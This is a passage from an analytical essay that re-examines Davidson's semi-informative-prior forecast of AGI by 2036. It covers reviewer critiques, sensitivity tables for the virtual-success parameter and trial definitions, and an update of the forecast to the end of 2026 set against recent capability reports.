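Hajek and Strasser thought the final figure, 7.3% in the draft they read, was too precise given how vague the question was and how subjective the inputs were. They suggested a wider range or an imprecise probability, because they thought so little evidence might not justify any single number.

The economist Robin Hanson complained about both the presentation and the model. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) contrasts papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them and make the reader search for them. Davidson's treatment of v is a fair example of scattering. He gives his reasons for the range in the main text and his reasons for not using virtual observations in an appendix, and only the tables of inputs at the end show that his lowest forecast uses v = 0.5 while the others use 1.

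Hanson objected that the model leaves out too much to be trusted at low percentiles. If the true distribution is a lump and the model's falls from the start, the two differ most in the early years. He was more comfortable using such a model to estimate a median. With N = 300 and v = 1, the years 2021 to 2036 run from about the 18th to the 21st percentile of the waiting time measured from 1956 (writer's calculation), so the headline forecast is the kind of estimate he trusted least. The conjunctive model partly answers this objection because it gives a low chance of success in the early years.

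Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who works on reasoning about uncertainty, thought the forecast was probably as reasonable as any other single estimate, but he did not want a single estimate. He compared a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias. Both have a 1/2 chance of heads on the next toss, even though we know less about the second coin. In Davidson's model, v represents this difference. The fair coin has an infinite v, so its chance of heads is still 1/2 after ten tails in a row. For an unknown coin with v = 1, the chance falls to 1/12. A forecast that gives only a probability for 2036 leaves out this difference. Halpern would keep a set of weighted distributions and choose the action that minimises weighted regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best action available.

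Davidson replied that averaging the distributions is fine for anyone who maximises expected utility, and that he had wanted to start with the simplest analysis. He agreed that the choice of decision rule can matter and gave an example with five equally weighted distributions, one of which implies that AGI is near. Investing in AI safety pays 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far, and not investing pays 1 either way. The expected payoff of investing is 0.6, so a person who maximises expected utility would not invest. Halpern's rule favours investing, because the worst regret from investing is 1 and the worst from not investing is 2. A forecaster who followed Halpern would likewise keep the distributions for v = 0.5 and v = 1 separate and work out what each implies for the decision.

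## How much the forecast changes with the number

### Calendar-year trials

The table gives the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 for a forecaster who has counted 64 failed years since 1956. Each row uses a different first-trial probability, and the last column shows the limit in which the forecaster is certain of the yearly chance of AGI. Davidson publishes the same figures, mostly to fewer digits, and recomputing them from the update formula revealed no errors.

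| First-trial probability | v = 0.1 | v = 0.25 | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 | v = 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% | 12.7% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| 1/300 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, raising v a hundredfold increases the forecast from 1.6% to 5.1%. Within the preferred range of 0.5 to 1 for v, the forecast only moves from 3.6% to 4.2%. Varying the first-trial probability across its own preferred range has a much larger effect, giving forecasts from 1.5% to 8.9% when v = 1.

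The pattern in the table comes from the ratio n/(vN), the number of real failures per virtual observation. The update formula is the same as

E(p) = (1/N) × 1/(1 + n/(vN)),

so this ratio alone decides what share of the original estimate survives. With N = 300 and v = 1 the ratio is 64/300, or 0.21, and 82% of the estimate survives. With v = 0.5 the share is 70%, with v = 0.1 it is 32%, and with v = 10 it is 98%.

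Halving v doubles the ratio. This lowers the estimate for next year by 2% if v starts at 10, and by 40% if v starts at 0.1 (writer's calculations). The forecast is therefore much more sensitive to v when v is low. A forecaster who uses v = 1 and a first-trial probability of 1/300 can add at most one percentage point to the forecast by raising v, but could reduce it almost to zero by lowering v.

A lower first-trial probability means a larger N, which makes the ratio smaller and v less important. Epoch AI's guide mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the 2036 forecast. If the first-trial probability were 4%, v would matter a good deal. Lowering v from 1 to 0.5 would then cut the forecast from 15% to 9% (writer's calculation).

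When the number of failures (n) is much larger than the number of virtual observations (N), E(p) is close to v/n, and N hardly matters. The number of virtual successes (v) therefore sets a ceiling on the forecast. Davidson notes that the ceiling is 20% for v = 1, however high the first-trial probability. It is 10.6% for v = 0.5 and 2.2% for v = 0.1 (writer's calculations).

Davidson concludes that a forecast below about 5% must come mainly from pessimism about AGI before research began, because the failures since 1956 are not enough to justify it. The ceiling affects this conclusion, because the failures would be enough if v were 0.1. It therefore relies on his argument that such a low v makes people update too much.

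### Adjusting the first-trial probability

A lower v also reduces the chance of success over the first century of research. A forecaster who chose N to give that century a particular chance of success would have to raise the first-trial probability to compensate. In Davidson's example, the forecaster wants that chance to be roughly 50%. With v = 1, this requires a first-trial probability of about 1/100, and the 2036 forecast is 8.9%. With v = 0.5, the forecaster raises the first-trial probability to 1/50 and gets 8.0%. The forecast falls by 0.9 points, compared with 2.5 points if the first-trial probability stays at 1/100.

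The example makes the compensation look larger than it is. With v = 0.5, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 56% chance of success in the first century. The value that gives 50% is about 1/68, which leads to a forecast of 7.3% and a fall of 1.6 points (writer's calculation). Compensation therefore removes about a third of the effect, not two-thirds. (His summary puts the effect at less than two points when the first-trial probability is 1/100, which is true with this compensation but not without it.)

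Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first century when v = 1. Keeping that chance at 25% with v = 0.5 requires a first-trial probability of about 1/258, which raises the forecast from 3.6% to 3.9% (writer's calculation). The 3.9% figure is the fairer one to compare with 4.2%, since Davidson considered the chances over the first fifty and hundred years when he chose 1/300.

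Raising the first-trial probability compensates less for forecasters who are already very optimistic. In a footnote, Davidson tries a 50% chance for the first fifty years, and the forecast still falls from 12% to 8.9%. The forecast is already near the ceiling for v = 0.5 at that first-trial probability, so raising the probability further adds little.

### Trials that track effort

v matters more when trials follow researcher-years or computation, because both have grown quickly and more trials have failed. Davidson repeated his calculations with v = 0.5 and found the following changes, with failures counted from 1956.

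| Trial definition and estimate | v = 1 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years, low | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Researcher-years, central | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Researcher-years, high | 15% | 8.8% |
| Computation, low | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Computation, central | 12% | 9.2% |
| Computation, high | 22% | 13% |

The central researcher-year result is easy to reproduce approximately. At about 2.5 trials a year, 160 past failures and 40 future trials give a forecast of 8.0% for N = 300 and v = 1. With v = 0.5, the next trial has a 1/620 chance of success, the denominator rises by 2 with each failure, and the forecast is 5.9% (writer's calculations). At v = 1, there are 0.53 real failures per virtual observation, compared with 0.21 for calendar years. Halving v lowers the forecast by about a quarter, compared with a sixth for calendar years.

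The high estimate for computation assumes that someone will spend $100 billion on a single training run by 2036, and that doubling computation helps as much as doubling the total research done. About 4,100 trials have failed since 1956, compared with roughly 1,270 virtual observations at v = 1. With this many failures, the forecast is close to its maximum, which is 26% for v = 1 and 14% for v = 0.5 (writer's calculations). Halving v lowers the forecast because it nearly halves this maximum.

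The central estimate for computation falls less, partly because of how Davidson sets its first-trial probability. His method, which he calls the lifetime anchor, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses 10^24 operations, his estimate of the computation a human brain does in thirty years. A forecaster who lowers v has to raise the first-trial probability to keep that 50%, which offsets some of the fall in the estimate.

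### Start-times and horizons

If the forecaster starts counting in 2000, only 20 calendar years have passed without AGI, so there is less evidence to update on and v has less effect. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the forecast from 11.9% to 9.9%, a relative drop of 17%. If counting starts in 1956, the same change reduces the forecast by 29% (writer's calculations).

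Davidson says that this weakening does not significantly change his highest forecasts, which use the late start-time. But one of these, the researcher-year forecast, falls from 25% to about 17.5% (writer's calculation). It assumes that AI research grows by 16% a year, so each year counts as about 3.5 trials. The late start-time leaves only about 70 failed trials, those since 2000, but another 56 or so will take place by the end of 2036, and the forecaster keeps lowering the estimate as those fail too.

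In Davidson's evolutionary anchor model, a lower v slightly raises the forecast. The model starts at 10^21 operations, roughly enough to run a system as powerful as the brain for two weeks. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 10^41 operations, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution. By 2020, GPT-3 had covered only about two and a half of those twenty orders of magnitude. With a $100 billion training run, the forecast is 22% for v = 1 and 23% for v = 0.5 (writer's calculation for v = 0.5). Lowering v while keeping the 50% fixed puts more of the probability early in the range, and most of that early part is still to come.

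Very early start-times have the opposite effect. Davidson considers counting from 5000 BC, with each year weighted by how much technological progress took place in it, which adds 139 failed trials before 1956. At 1/100, the forecast is then 5.0% with v = 1 and 3.0% with v = 0.5 (writer's calculation for v = 0.5). Keeping the 1956 start-time and adding the earlier failures to N gives the same result. A footnote in his report multiplies these failures by v before adding them, but the update formula divides them by v, so the two agree only when v = 1.

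The gap between the forecasts for v = 1 and v = 0.5 is wider at longer horizons. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a 1956 start-time, the chance of AGI by 2100 is 33% for v = 1 and 23% for v = 0.5, a gap of ten percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 2036. The gap grows mostly because both forecasts are larger. Lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the forecast by about 29% at both dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the reduction grows slightly, from 16% for 2036 to 18% for 2100, when the forecasts are 18.1% for v = 1 and 14.7% for v = 0.5 (writer's calculations).

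### The combined forecast

Davidson reports that using v = 0.5 throughout his central calculation lowers the combined forecast from 7.3% to 6.6%. (He also gives the 7.3% result as 7.5%, and rounds it to 8% for his headline figure.) The combined forecast falls by only about a tenth, while the central researcher-year forecast falls by more than a quarter.

The evolutionary anchor explains the difference. It has only 15% of the initial weight but supplies about two-fifths of the combined forecast, and a lower v slightly increases its contribution. In an approximate reconstruction, lowering v reduces the combined forecast from 7.4% to 6.5%. Without the evolutionary anchor, the forecast falls from 5.5% to 4.3%, a loss of more than a fifth (writer's calculations). The combined forecast therefore changes little partly because Davidson included a model with a late start-time, and readers who distrust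 comparisons with evolution can expect v to matter more.

Davidson uses v = 0.5 only in his low-end calculation, which widens his range very little. The low-end forecast is low mainly because it assumes a first-trial probability of 1/1000, and with v = 1 it would be 1.4% instead of 1.3%. Using v = 0.5 at the high end would have a larger effect, lowering the forecast from 18% to about 15% (writer's calculations).

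For researcher-years, lowering v to 0.5 reduces Davidson's central forecast from 8% to 6%, while using a later start-time of 2000 instead raises it to 10%. He treats these changes as cancelling out because he gives the two possibilities roughly equal weight. He warns that adopting both at once gives a forecast slightly above the original 8%, at about 8.7% (writer's calculation).

### The forecast at the end of 2026

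Six more years have now passed. They count as failures only if AGI, as Davidson defines it, has not arrived. His definition requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, so large gaps in ability rule a system out, even if some people consider it nearly AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

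Such gaps remain. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from the ordinary work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests, which included graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models scored 65% on average.

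If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, n = 70 and m = 10. With N = 300, the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%, for v = 1 and 2.2% for v = 0.5. With researcher-year trials, and assuming that research kept growing at 11% a year, the probabilities are 5.0% and 3.6% (writer's calculations).

The calendar-year forecasts have fallen by more than a third since 2020, almost entirely because less time is left. If the forecaster had learned nothing from the six failures and had ten years to go instead of sixteen, the forecast would be 2.7% for v = 1 and 2.3% for v = 0.5. The failures account for less than a twentieth of the drop in both cases. By contrast, the forecast for a sixteen-year period has barely changed. For v = 1, the forecast to the end of 2042 is 4.2%, the same to one decimal place as the sixteen-year forecast made at the end of 2020. For v = 0.5, it has fallen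 from 3.6% to 3.5% (writer's calculations).

### Comparison with current forecasts

These numbers are far below most current forecasts. Sarma and colleagues reported central estimates in the 2030s, which imply about a 50% chance of AGI by some year in that decade. Even their survey median of 2047 is much earlier than Davidson's central inputs imply.

No value of v between 0.5 and 1 closes this gap. With calendar-year trials and a 1956 start-time, the highest possible forecast for AGI by 2036 is now 12.5% for v = 1 and 6.5% for v = 0.5. A forecaster who is certain of the yearly chance has no such limit, but would need to set that chance at about 1/15 to reach 50% by 2036. At that rate, the probability of seventy failures in a row would have been 1 in 128 (writer's calculations).

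The gap comes mostly from the evidence about AI progress that Davidson withheld from his isolated forecaster. A year in which the best AI models earn two-thirds of the marks on real office work counts as a failure, just as 1957 does. The forecaster could not even use the judgement in 2021 that AGI would not arrive before 2023, because it would have relied on knowing how capable AI systems were.

In 2021, Davidson thought the state of AI should lower his forecast's probability of AGI in the next few years, because AI systems were not close to matching people at tasks such as running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research. Expert surveys supported a higher probability, and so did a draft report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra on how much computation it would take to train a transformative system.

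The argument for lowering the forecast is weaker now. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which is scientific research. The Epoch AI tests still support some caution about the next few years. But Hong and colleagues report that when Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to automate his own job, the AI failed every task. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Automating one researcher's tasks would fall well short of AGI, but the calendar-year model gives AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 (writer's calculation).

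The choice of v makes little difference to a forecaster who does use evidence about AI progress. By Bayes' rule, raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 50% requires evidence that is 37 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it will not. Starting from 2.2%, the evidence has to be 44 times as likely (writer's calculations). Few people could judge the strength of such evidence precisely enough to distinguish 37 from 44.
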